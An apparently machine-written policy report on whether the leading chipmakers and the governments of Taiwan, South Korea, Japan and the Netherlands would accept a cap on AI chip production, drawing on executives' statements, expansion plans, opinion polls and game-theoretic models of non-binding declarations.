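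In August 2025 SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won predicted that AI agents would take over many routine tasks and urged employees to learn the technology quickly, according to Lee (2025), in *SK chief warns employees that AI will take their jobs soon*. "Outsourcing our thinking to AI could become a serious problem," he told a business forum on Jeju Island in July 2026, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group Chairman calls for Korea to export 'intelligence'*. At the same event he compared AI to a four-year-old child that would need more and more memory chips as it grew up, according to Herald Business' *Chey Tae-won urges Korea to export 'intelligence,' not just memory chips*.

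On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Chey warned that a bubble could form if investment in AI did not earn enough, according to The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026). His solution was better business models, so that profits from AI could pay for further growth. According to the same article, he named safety, along with speed and scale, as a pillar of SK's strategy, but he is not reported to have explained what safety would require.

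The calls to slow down do not seem to have changed his plans. In mid-November he told the heads of SK's companies to expand beyond chips and energy into AI models and services, according to The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for AI expansion beyond chips into models, services* (2026). A week later, at a forum in Tokyo, he said that "we need new governance and systems". He was talking about redesigning universities and society for an age of AI, not about regulating AI, according to The Korea Times' *SK chair urges Korea-Japan joint AI talent development program* (2026).

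### ASML: opposition to Europe's AI rules

Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has taken the firmest position on regulation and opposes much of it. He told Politico in May 2026 that the EU's AI Act put up obstacles before European companies had learned to walk, according to tportal's *Šef najvrjednije europske IT kompanije oštro*, a Croatian report. He warned that companies would develop AI elsewhere if they could not do so in Europe. Earlier that month, ASML and companies including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral AI had told the president of the European Commission that the Act could weaken European firms. Most of these companies later joined the industrial coalition that met in Paris in December.

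His complaint was that Europe regulates too early and with too little advice from industry, rather than about the danger of AI systems. Someone who feared loss of control could agree with parts of it. ASML also has a financial interest through its stake in Mistral, which the Act regulates. Still, if he thinks the duties on AI developers go too far, he seems unlikely to welcome a cap on the machines his own company makes.

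Fouquet gave more direct evidence in a June interview with the Financial Times. The Commission had proposed emergency powers to direct the supply of chips during shortages, and he asked how Europe could intervene in a supply chain it did not have, according to tportal's *Šef najvrjednije europske IT tvrtke*. He thought the Commission was too tempted to do industry's job. A production cap would involve much more intervention, since officials would decide how much the industry could make every year, not only in an emergency.

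### What the companies tell their investors

Listed companies have to tell investors about serious risks to their business. TSMC does this in Form 20-F, which it files with the American securities regulator, and the other three publish their own annual reports. The search did not cover these filings, so how much the four companies say in them about the danger of AI systems is still an open question. Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on AI ethics, but a sustainability report is not a formal risk disclosure.

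Even if the filings never mentioned AI risk, that would be weak evidence of what the companies' leaders think. Filings describe what could hurt shareholders, so a company that considered advanced AI a danger to the world might mention it only if it expected lawsuits, new laws or lost orders. A filing that does discuss AI safety might refer only to mistakes in the company's own use of AI tools.

### What the expansion plans show

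TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, and more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wei told investors that TSMC would build 13 plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next few years. It previously had only four or five under construction at a time, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC expects its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, the newest it makes in volume, to more than double in 2027.

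ASML aimed to make up to 50 percent more of its newest EUV systems in 2026, and each system it installs weakens any limit the Dutch impose later. Fouquet still thinks the industry is building too slowly, and told a conference in Antwerp that "there is a bottleneck" (Vels, 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*).

The search did not cover HBM capacity or capital spending at Samsung and SK Hynix, so this section cannot compare them with TSMC. SK Group is also becoming a large user of AI hardware, so a cap could hurt it as a buyer of accelerators as well as a seller of memory. It is building a data centre in Ulsan with Amazon Web Services, due to open in the second half of 2027. Chey said in September that the centre's planned capacity had grown to nearly 900 megawatts. That would power about 450,000 accelerators if each needed 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

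These plans are better evidence than speeches because they are expensive to reverse. A company that expected governments to cap chip output before 2030 would hesitate to start so many plants at once. But the plans don't show that the company's leaders think AI is safe. An executive could worry about AI and still expand, because a competitor would take any order he refused. Wei gave this commercial reason in October, saying TSMC did not want to "leave food on the table for others", according to UDN.

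The spending also gives the companies a stronger reason to oppose a cap. Every plant under construction adds workers, suppliers and lenders who would lose money if it stood idle.

### Could a cap suit the companies it restricts?

Still, an established chipmaker could do well under a cap. Scarcity raises prices, and memory makers have profited greatly from it. Wei said in June that he envied their 80 percent gross margins, according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand, would 'like' to hike prices*. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product.) TSMC's own margin was about 66 percent in the third quarter, so it might have room to charge more. Nvidia could probably afford to pay more, because TSMC's fee is a small part of an accelerator's price.

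A cap would also protect companies from building too much capacity. Samsung and SK Hynix both lost heavily on memory in 2023, when demand fell after a boom. Each company has a reason to keep building as long as its rivals do, even if all of them would be safer with less capacity. Competition law forbids them from agreeing to stop. Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices. Governments could legally impose a limit that the companies can't agree on among themselves, and it would also make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

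The difficulty is how far prices would have to rise. If the cost of making each chip stays the same, the price increase that makes up for lost growth is:

price rise needed = growth in output forgone × gross margin

TSMC expects its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by somewhat more than 50 percent a year between 2024 and 2029. The table assumes growth of 55 percent a year, all from higher output, and a gross margin of 66 percent.

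| Time for which a cap keeps output flat | Growth in output forgone | Price rise needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 55% | 36% |
| Two years | 140% | 93% |
| Three years | 272% | 180% |

TSMC could perhaps make up for one year of lost growth by raising prices. After three years it would have to charge nearly three times today's price, and governments would probably control prices or tax the profits before then. Nvidia and the memory makers would also compete with TSMC for any extra money buyers would pay.

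The timing is also bad. A cap adopted before TSMC began its present expansion might have prevented overbuilding. If governments adopted one now, it would leave the industry overbuilt, because almost 20 new plants would open and could not all be used.

A cap would not benefit the companies equally either. SK Hynix might like one that preserved its lead in HBM, but Samsung, which has been catching up, would want room to keep growing. ASML would gain least, because higher chip prices would not make up for its lost orders.

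The argument for a cap is strongest if the AI boom is about to end, because the growth in the table would then never happen. A cap would cost the companies little and save them from some bad investments. Chey takes the risk of a bubble seriously and might be open to this argument, but his plans for SK assume that demand will keep growing. TSMC says it sees no sign of a downturn.

No executive at the four companies is known to have said publicly that a cap would help or harm the business, though the search did not look for this specifically. An executive who saw advantages in a cap would have good reason to keep quiet, since publicly praising restricted output could attract competition regulators and anger customers. The closest remark is Wei's comment on the memory makers' margins, to which he added, "but I would never do that". He was referring to their abrupt price rises, not to a limit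 on output.

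## Public opinion on AI risk in the four societies

If many voters wanted limits on AI chips, a government might accept the economic cost despite opposition from its chipmakers. Polls show little sign of such pressure in the four societies, but no known poll in any of them has included a question about restricting chips. Three large international surveys on how people feel about AI and whether they trust it cover Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but none covers Taiwan.

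### What the international surveys covered

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) analyses a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between 8 January and 26 April 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, an average of about 1,200 per country. It interviewed people in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands by phone.

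*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a report by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, draws on an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. Each country's sample had between 1,001 and 1,098 people. The China sample covered only the mainland and excluded Taiwan, according to an endnote.

The polling company Ipsos runs the third survey, the AI Monitor, every year. The 2025 edition surveyed 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It covered 30 countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Across all 30 countries, 52 percent of respondents said AI products made them nervous, two percentage points more than a year earlier. Ipsos may have published newer figures since.

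All the interviews took place at least eleven months before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, so the surveys are a baseline and can't show how people reacted to the incidents of 2026.

### How worried people were

The first three rows of the table give answers to Pew Research Center's question about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel" (*Topline questionnaire*, 2025). The other rows come from the Melbourne survey.

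| Measure | Japan | South Korea | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 28% | 16% | 34% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 55% | 61% | 48% |
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Benefits of AI outweigh the risks | 41% | 49% | 31% |
| Average concern about risks, from 1 (low) to 5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Current rules and safeguards are adequate | 23% | 37% | 35% |

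The Dutch were more sceptical of AI than the Japanese or South Koreans. The share of Dutch respondents at least moderately concerned about AI's risks rose from 67 percent in 2022 to 85 percent in 2024, the largest increase among the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers surveyed in both years. Average concern hardly changed in Japan and South Korea.

How worried South Koreans appear depends heavily on the question. Of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI, yet its average concern in the Melbourne survey was as high as the Dutch figure. Both results can be right, because Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and someone can worry a good deal about hacking while looking forward to AI even more.

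Japan's low average also calls for some caution. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement with Ipsos's eight statements about AI, which cover excitement and trust as well as nervousness. Japanese respondents may be less inclined to agree with survey statements of any kind, or they may feel less strongly about AI. They were close to the middle of the range on Pew's question, which did not rely on agreement.

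### Which dangers they had in mind

The Melbourne researchers asked about 13 possible harms. Across all 47 countries, 85 percent of people were at least moderately concerned about cybersecurity, 82 percent about misinformation and 80 percent about job losses. The list did not include loss of control. The nearest items were "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use", but a person could worry about both without imagining an AI system that people cannot stop. Pew's question about daily life is even less specific, so neither survey can show whether the Dutch or the Koreans share the fears behind the calls to slow down.

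The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun mailed questionnaires to 3,000 randomly chosen voters and received 1,827 valid replies, UDN reported. Of the respondents, 78 percent saw the prospect of AI one day surpassing human intelligence as a threat, and 20 percent did not. Even among those optimistic about a future with AI, 73 percent saw a threat. UDN did not give the poll's dates, but the poll predates the incidents of summer 2026.

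That majority is striking because Japan looks calm in the international surveys. But "threat" could mean losing a job or a sense of human importance, as well as losing control. Yet 65 percent of the same voters thought AI would make people happier, while 30 percent thought it would not. Almost half (47 percent) expected that using AI would weaken people's ability to think. The poll suggests that many Japanese voters would take a warning about very capable AI seriously, but it doesn't show what they would want the government to do.

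### Support for regulation, and whom people trust with it

Majorities in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands said in the Melbourne survey that AI needed regulation. At least 60 percent of respondents in every country surveyed also supported international laws on AI. A campaigner for a chip cap could fairly cite this as evidence that voters accept international rules in principle.

Many of the survey's questions were about a particular use of AI, such as health care or recruitment, so respondents might have taken "regulation" to mean privacy rules or a human check on hiring decisions. Across all the countries surveyed, 87 percent of respondents wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation. South Korea's labelling rules meet some of that demand without affecting how much computing power a developer uses.

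In Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, fewer than 17 percent of respondents were aware of any law or policy that applied to AI. Only 23 percent of Japanese respondents considered the rules adequate, but because so few knew of any, most were expressing a general lack of confidence rather than judging particular laws. Japan's Diet had not yet passed the AI Promotion Act, and South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act during the survey.

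Pew asked how much people trusted various governments to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", which is a more useful question for judging an international agreement. The table shows the share who had some or a lot of trust.

| Regulator | Japan | South Korea | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| The European Union | 43% | 53% | 68% |
| The United States | 41% | 58% | 35% |
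| China | 7% | 21% | 25% |

More than 60 percent of people in each of the three countries distrusted China as a regulator of AI, and 56 percent of the Dutch distrusted the United States. Politicians could easily use this distrust to argue against the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China would initially set any ceiling on chip output. That argument would be harder to make against a plan in which each government divided up its own quota, although in Japan only about as many people trusted their own country as distrusted it.

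Pew's question was about the use of AI, so people might answer differently about chip factories. Poushter and colleagues also found that trust in a regulator closely followed people's general opinion of it. Much of the Japanese distrust probably reflects relations with China and has little to do with AI policy, but a chip agreement would still face that distrust.

### Polls since the summer of 2026

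After Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, pollsters elsewhere did ask about slowing AI development. Between 13 and 15 September, the research company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

Between 45 and 51 percent of people polled in each country said that AI was already advanced enough and that development of more powerful systems should pause, while between 31 and 40 percent wanted development to continue. Between 55 and 65 percent thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12 percent thought it almost certain.

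As Irtafax describes it, the first question joined two ideas, so someone who was merely satisfied with today's chatbots might have chosen the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll that offered a milder choice. CBS and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but slowing it down was popular, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Many Americans apparently want to go more slowly and stay ahead, which is possible only if China slows down too.

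Support for a pause in September 2026 differed by less than six points across all six countries polled, although their general concern about AI had differed more. In early 2025, 50 percent of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 29 percent of Germans, almost the same share as in Japan. General concern about AI in daily life therefore seems to be a poor guide to what people think about the most powerful models, and calmer countries would not necessarily reject a pause. The Dutch might answer as people in the six countries did, because in Pew's survey they were about as concerned as the French and slightly more so than the Germans.

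No known poll repeated an earlier question in Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands or Taiwan after the summer, so there is no measure of whether opinion changed. The search was limited and did not properly cover pollsters who publish in Japanese, Korean, Dutch or Chinese. Some of them may well have asked about pausing AI, but a question about how many chips factories should make seems much less likely, because few politicians had proposed such a limit.

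### The missing Taiwanese figures

The international surveys leave out Taiwan, though Pew has surveyed it on religion and identity and it has experienced pollsters of its own. National Chengchi University's Election Study Center has tracked political attitudes for decades. Academia Sinica, the national research academy, runs long-term social surveys, and TWNIC, which manages Taiwan's internet domain names, publishes regular surveys of internet use. The search for this report found none of their results on AI, so it is unclear whether they have asked about anything more alarming than fraud, privacy or jobs.

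Even a good Taiwanese figure would not be directly comparable with those in the tables above. South Koreans appear unusually relaxed on Pew's question but as worried as the Dutch on the Melbourne one, and a Taiwanese pollster's different wording could shift Taiwan's result just as much. An online panel could also skew the result, because it attracts people who are comfortable with technology. A poll from October 2026 would measure reactions to a summer of AI incidents that had not happened when Pew telephoned people in Seoul and Tokyo. The best solution would be for a Taiwanese institute to use Pew's exact question and for someone to repeat it in the other three societies at the same time.

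Questions about chips would be even harder to compare. For a Dutch respondent, a limit on ASML is mostly about jobs and trade, while a Taiwanese respondent might think a limit on chips means giving up part of the island's protection from China.

### AI at elections

Politicians in the four societies campaign on AI, mostly by promising more of it. In South Korea's presidential election of June 2025, Lee Jae-myung promised 100 trillion won of public and private investment in AI, and his main conservative opponent also promised heavy investment. Voters who feared AI could not choose a major candidate who offered to slow it down.

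Japan has a small party, Team Mirai, whose identity is closely tied to AI. The AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded it in 2025, and it won a seat in the upper house that July. The party wants politicians and officials to make better use of technology, so its success is evidence of enthusiasm about AI rather than alarm.

In the Netherlands, housing and migration dominated the October 2025 general election. Volt, whose leader later asked for a "breathing space" for uncontrolled models, won one of the 150 seats in the House of Representatives. The Christian Democrats won 18 and support an AI safety institute, which is a much smaller step than a slowdown.

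The Japanese news agency Kyodo polled voters by telephone on 14 and 15 November 2026, less than a week after Takaichi warned other leaders about losing control of AI. 世界新聞網's *日本共同社民調曝 63%受訪者認為消費稅減稅抗通膨「效果不大」* reported questions about a consumption tax cut, subsidies and cyberattacks on companies, but none about AI risk. This is weak evidence that voters had other priorities, because newspapers rarely report every question. Support for Takaichi's cabinet was 50.4 percent, almost unchanged from October, which suggests that staying out of the Paris Call did her no great harm.

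Cyberattacks may be the issue that leads voters to press governments on AI. In the Kyodo poll, 59 percent said the government was responding too slowly to attacks on companies, while 33 percent thought it was acting quickly. That gives Takaichi a reason to continue with the defences and reporting duties she is already planning, but not to limit sales of silicon wafers.

### What voters would lose

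We found no surveys of how much people in the four societies value their chip industries, so we infer this from their politics. In Taiwan, even appearing to give the industry away is politically dangerous for a government. When TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou, of the opposition Kuomintang, accused the government of selling the company to the Americans. A president who agreed to reduce TSMC's output in Taiwan could expect much harsher criticism.

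South Korean voters have a direct financial interest because millions of them own Samsung shares, which fell after Amodei's essay. In 2024, the Dutch government put together 2.5 billion euros for housing, transport and education around Eindhoven because it feared losing ASML, which had considered expanding abroad. Japan might face less public resistance, since few people outside the industry could say what Tokyo Electron or Shin-Etsu Chemical makes, but new factories in Kumamoto and Hokkaido have given those two regions a visible stake in the industry.

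Public opinion therefore leaves these governments considerable freedom to regulate AI developers, most of which are foreign. It probably leaves them less freedom to limit chips, because the losses would fall on identifiable workers and shareholders at home, while the benefit would be the absence of a disaster. Voters might accept those losses after a serious incident in their own country. In Japan, 78 percent of voters see a threat in AI that surpasses people, which suggests they would listen to a warning, but nobody has yet asked them what they would give up to prevent that threat.

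## Do non-binding declarations reveal willingness?

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have signed several declarations on AI risk, which a supporter of a chip cap might take as a sign that they would accept one. A sceptic would answer that they gave up nothing by signing. Economists and political scientists have studied this disagreement for decades, mostly by asking who else would have signed. Even a sincere declaration can tell outsiders very little, because a government that did not mean it would have signed too.

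### When a costless statement is believable

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that take no money or effort to send, bind nobody and can't be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, to explain when people should believe such messages. Sally knows her own ability, but the employer doesn't. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie. But if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

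A government at an AI summit usually gains some prestige and goodwill by appearing responsible, whether or not it would restrict its own industry.

Many real cases fall between these extremes, because a government may want to exaggerate its willingness only a little. If it seemed too willing, others would ask it for concessions it didn't want to make. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in such cases the sender, here the government, can credibly report only a broad range, not an exact position. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof of one theorem but confirmed the theorem itself.

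Suppose willingness runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each government wants others to think it 0.1 more willing than it is. It can then send only two believable messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Others would estimate its willingness at 0.15, the middle of the range, after the first message and at 0.65 after the second. A government at exactly 0.3 wants them to think 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. A less willing government prefers the lower message because the higher one would exaggerate its willingness too much. If governments want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message is believable.

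The summit declarations are about as vague as this model predicts. A government willing to accept strict limits on AI and one willing to accept almost none could both promise at Bletchley to work with others on the risks.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their statements more credible. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters at home would punish them for breaking.

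In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. He acknowledged that his argument for ruling out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers a model in which leaders can bluff, because mobilising troops both costs money and improves a country's chances in a war.

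A declaration constrains a government only if others would notice and object when the government broke it. Few people in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands know of any law or policy on AI, so a government that ignored the Seoul declarations would have little to fear from voters. Foreign governments pay closer attention, but they would struggle to prove that anyone had broken a promise to "take note of" something.

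*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI and adds two more kinds of cost. The last column of the table extends the paper's scheme to a chip cap.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | CSET's examples | What it could mean for a chip cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | If it breaks its word | AI policy statements, votes in international bodies | Promising parliament a cap by a certain date |
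| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities | Paying chipmakers to cancel planned factories |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Accounting for the AI chips in data centres | Publishing audited production figures every year |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover some later | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | Helping chipmakers convert production lines to other products |

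CSET treats public statements as commitments that can hurt a government if it breaks them. This seems to contradict the sceptics, but the difference is mostly in how large the loss is. Breaking a vague declaration does some damage to a government's reputation, but cancelling a chip factory could cost billions of dollars. None of the four governments is known to have taken any of the steps in the last column.

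CSET also points out that a commitment is more credible when public and private leaders give compatible messages. The Dutch government's interest in "compute governance" would therefore be more credible if ASML supported it, but ASML's chief executive has complained that Europe already regulates AI too much.

### Why governments keep easy promises

A defender of declarations might point out that governments usually keep their international promises, even when nobody punishes them for failing. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that record but argued that governments may comply only because they promise things that are easy to do.

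Downs and colleagues measured the difficulty of an agreement by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes a country depart from what it would have done anyway. In their model, two countries both charge tariffs of 100 percent. To sustain a 5 percent reduction, each country needs to threaten only two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts are more tempting to break and need longer retaliation. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the pattern also applies to a chip cap, because a lower ceiling would give chipmakers more to gain from cheating.

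Their arms control examples are close to the subject of chips because they involve limits on hardware. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side had or was already building. The second agreement, SALT II, left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent, which largely matched both sides' plans.

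The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more of its signatories, and they cheated more. It let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but the finished ships were closer to 36,000 tons. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced. Governments under a chip cap could cheat similarly by understating each accelerator's performance, even if inspectors counted every chip correctly.

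Some deep agreements have worked without formal penalties. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and they did. Downs and colleagues discounted this and other late Cold War agreements because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That explanation is weaker for the missile treaty, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union ended.

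The AI declarations are shallow by this measure. Japan and South Korea would probably have tested AI models and written policies without them, and neither had to give up any chip production. Their compliance with the declarations is therefore poor evidence of whether they would comply with a cap on AI chips.

### The case for taking declarations seriously

Farrell and Rabin argue that talk can be useful even when there is no penalty for lying. Two friends who want to dine together can settle where to meet with one message, since neither has a reason to lie. Governments could be in a similar position if they all wanted a cap but each feared being the only one to accept it.

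The stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, shows how a declaration might help. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and rabbits. In Farrell and Rabin's version, both get 9 if they hunt the stag together and 7 if they both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Where *p* is the chance that the other hunter will go after the stag, it is worth joining only if:

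9*p* > 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 7/8

A hunter therefore needs to be almost 88 percent sure that the other will chase the stag. A conversation that raised this confidence from 80 to 90 percent would change the outcome without changing anyone's payoffs. Farrell and Rabin credit Robert Aumann with the objection that a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to chase the stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. They take this objection seriously but still suspect that talking would help.

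Talk is much less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. A cap would tempt rival suppliers in this way. If South Korea limited its high-bandwidth memory, the American firm Micron could take the orders. But most of the four governments' leading firms supply different parts of the same product. ASML would gain nothing from a limit on TSMC, because TSMC would buy fewer of its machines. The four therefore have more reason to fear American and Chinese competitors than to undercut one another.

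Coordination also requires each government to prefer a universal cap to no cap. A declaration can help by showing governments that others see the same danger. The ministers' statement at Seoul, which described AI evading human control, did this better than the vaguer texts from Paris and New Delhi. But a government could see that danger and still prefer testing models to a cap.

Informal agreements can also cover important subjects. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with one. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that governments choose such agreements because they are quick, easy to change and don't need ratification. But Lipson also argues that governments use them to avoid visible pledges and to make it easier to withdraw, which supports the sceptics.

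SALT II is a useful test because the United States never ratified it. Ronald Reagan disliked the treaty, but his administration promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union did the same, and the United States stayed within its main limits until 1986. An informal promise therefore restrained the United States for several years, though it was fairly easy to keep if Downs and colleagues are right that the limits matched existing plans.

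Declarations can also lead to stricter rules. In 1985, governments agreed to a convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on the chemicals damaging it. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later, and in 1990 governments strengthened it to phase out the main chemicals. Downs and colleagues argue that the original protocol changed little because most early cuts came before ratification, but their criticism applies less to the later phase-out.

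Japan's voluntary Hiroshima Process might develop in a similar way. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* proposed that governments require companies to submit the reports they now write voluntarily. Japan is already drafting legal reporting duties, though mainly because Claude Mythos frightened its government, not because of anything it had signed. And chemical companies had begun to develop substitutes for ozone-damaging products, whereas chipmakers have no comparable replacement for AI accelerators.

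### How much a signature should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. It can be written with odds, so that a chance of 10 percent becomes odds of 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × (share of willing governments that would do this ÷ share of unwilling governments that would do this)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a government would accept a chip cap, and that 95 percent of willing governments and 90 percent of unwilling ones would sign a declaration. A signature then raises that chance only to 10.5 percent. The table compares a signature with two more informative events and repeats the calculation from different starting probabilities. All the percentages are assumptions.

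| What the government does | Willing governments that would do it | Unwilling governments that would do it | New chance, starting from 2% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs an easy declaration | 95% | 90% | 2.1% | 10.5% | 31% |
| Passes a costly law | 50% | 5% | 17% | 53% | 81% |
| Refuses a text | 10% | 40% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 10% |

Passing the burdensome law is evidence that a government is willing, because unwilling governments rarely pass it. Half of willing governments don't pass it either, so a government without such a law could still be willing.

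Two people who fully agree on how informative the law was can still reach very different conclusions about a cap. Someone who gave a cap a 30 percent chance before the law passed will now think it very likely, while someone who gave it 2 percent will still think it unlikely.

To reveal willingness to limit AI chips, a law must also impose restrictions that unwilling governments would resist. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not limit sales of memory chips, so a government opposed to such limits could still pass it. If 50 percent of willing governments and 45 percent of unwilling ones would pass such a law, its passage would raise the chance that a government is willing from 10 percent to only 11 percent.

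Several signatures aren't necessarily strong evidence either. Japan and South Korea signed all five texts from the AI summits. If each signature were independent evidence as informative as the first row, the five together would raise the chance from 10 percent to about 13 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because a government that signed one text to please its allies would sign the next for the same reason.

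Signatures reveal less about willingness when drafters weaken a text to get more of them. Each objection they remove makes it easier for unwilling governments to sign, until willing and unwilling ones sign at almost the same rate. The New Delhi Declaration, signed by 90 countries, is probably close to that point.

### Whether governments and companies kept earlier promises

Since 1996, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored how well G7 members keep their promises. Its analysts choose about 20 commitments from each summit, check public information for action over the following year, and give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They convert the average to a percentage, so if every government made partial progress, the group would score 50 percent.

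G7 members have scored well on their AI commitments. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave them 94 percent on a 2024 commitment to make AI support inclusion and equal opportunities at work, with Japan in full compliance. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave them 88 percent on each of two 2025 commitments, one to keep investing in AI adoption by small firms, including their access to compute, and the other to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Japan complied only partially with both and had the lowest overall score that year, at 65 percent.

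These scores mainly show that governments keep promises to promote AI, and the compute promise would even tend to increase demand for chips. Going by the totals in Scott's *G7 France* (2026), G7 leaders made about 47 commitments on AI in 2025, and the analysts scored only two of them. Leaders also offered little on frontier safety to score. The governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from that summit, according to Shamir and Khullar's *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025).

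Scott puts average compliance with digital and AI commitments over a longer period at 74 percent, and Japan's at 71 percent. The average is best treated as rough, because it is hard to reconcile with her scores for individual summits, the lowest of which is 72 percent.

Scores across subjects fit the argument about easy promises fairly well. In 2025, members scored 100 percent on promoting investment in quantum technology, which most governments want anyway. They scored only 31 percent on developing a plan for a critical minerals market based on common standards, which could have changed how their industries buy materials. Japan received −1 on the minerals commitment. Two commitments are too few to establish a rule, though, and members also scored 100 percent on a biodiversity promise.

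A change of government can quickly reduce compliance. The United States' compliance score on its 2024 commitments fell from 95 percent in December 2024 to 75 percent by May 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. Japan has had two new prime ministers since the Seoul summit and South Korea has a new president, so even a declaration signed sincerely in 2024 may be weak evidence of the current leaders' willingness.

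Of the four governments, the scores directly cover only Japan. The EU, which ranked first in both reports, is a poor substitute for the Netherlands because the European Commission decided many of its actions. South Korea and Taiwan are not in the G7.

Companies have a weaker record on a promise more relevant to dangerous AI. By the Midas Project's count, ten of the sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit fell short in some way. The promise still had some use, since only a few developers had published a framework before Seoul and METR has since compared twelve. The search for this report did not cover other audits, which might judge the quality of the frameworks differently.

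Governments did more about testing. The United Kingdom and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan and South Korea followed in 2024. These institutes are the best evidence that declarations can lead to lasting institutions, although the British and American governments might well have created theirs without a declaration.

The institutes also cost little. Japan's began with about 30 staff, so founding it was a sunk cost in CSET's sense, but a tiny one compared with the price of a chip factory. At Seoul, ministers planned common risk thresholds that could have restricted what developers did, but the next summit's statement contained none.

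The number of warnings a government signs is also a poor guide to what it does afterwards. The Netherlands has signed more of them than Japan or South Korea, but in November 2026 it still had no national institute.

### When one government signs and another declines

A declaration helps distinguish between governments only if some sign it and others refuse, because it must then contain something that they valued differently. If the refusal rates in the table were right, a government's estimated chance of accepting a cap would fall from 10 percent to 2.7 percent after it refused such a declaration, and rise to about 14 percent after it signed. Signing the easier declaration would raise the estimate only to 10.5 percent.

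Japan signed the Seoul ministers' statement but declined the Paris Call, plausibly because the Paris Call went further on common evaluation and incident reporting. Fear of admitting the danger of loss of control can't explain the refusal, since both texts dealt with it.

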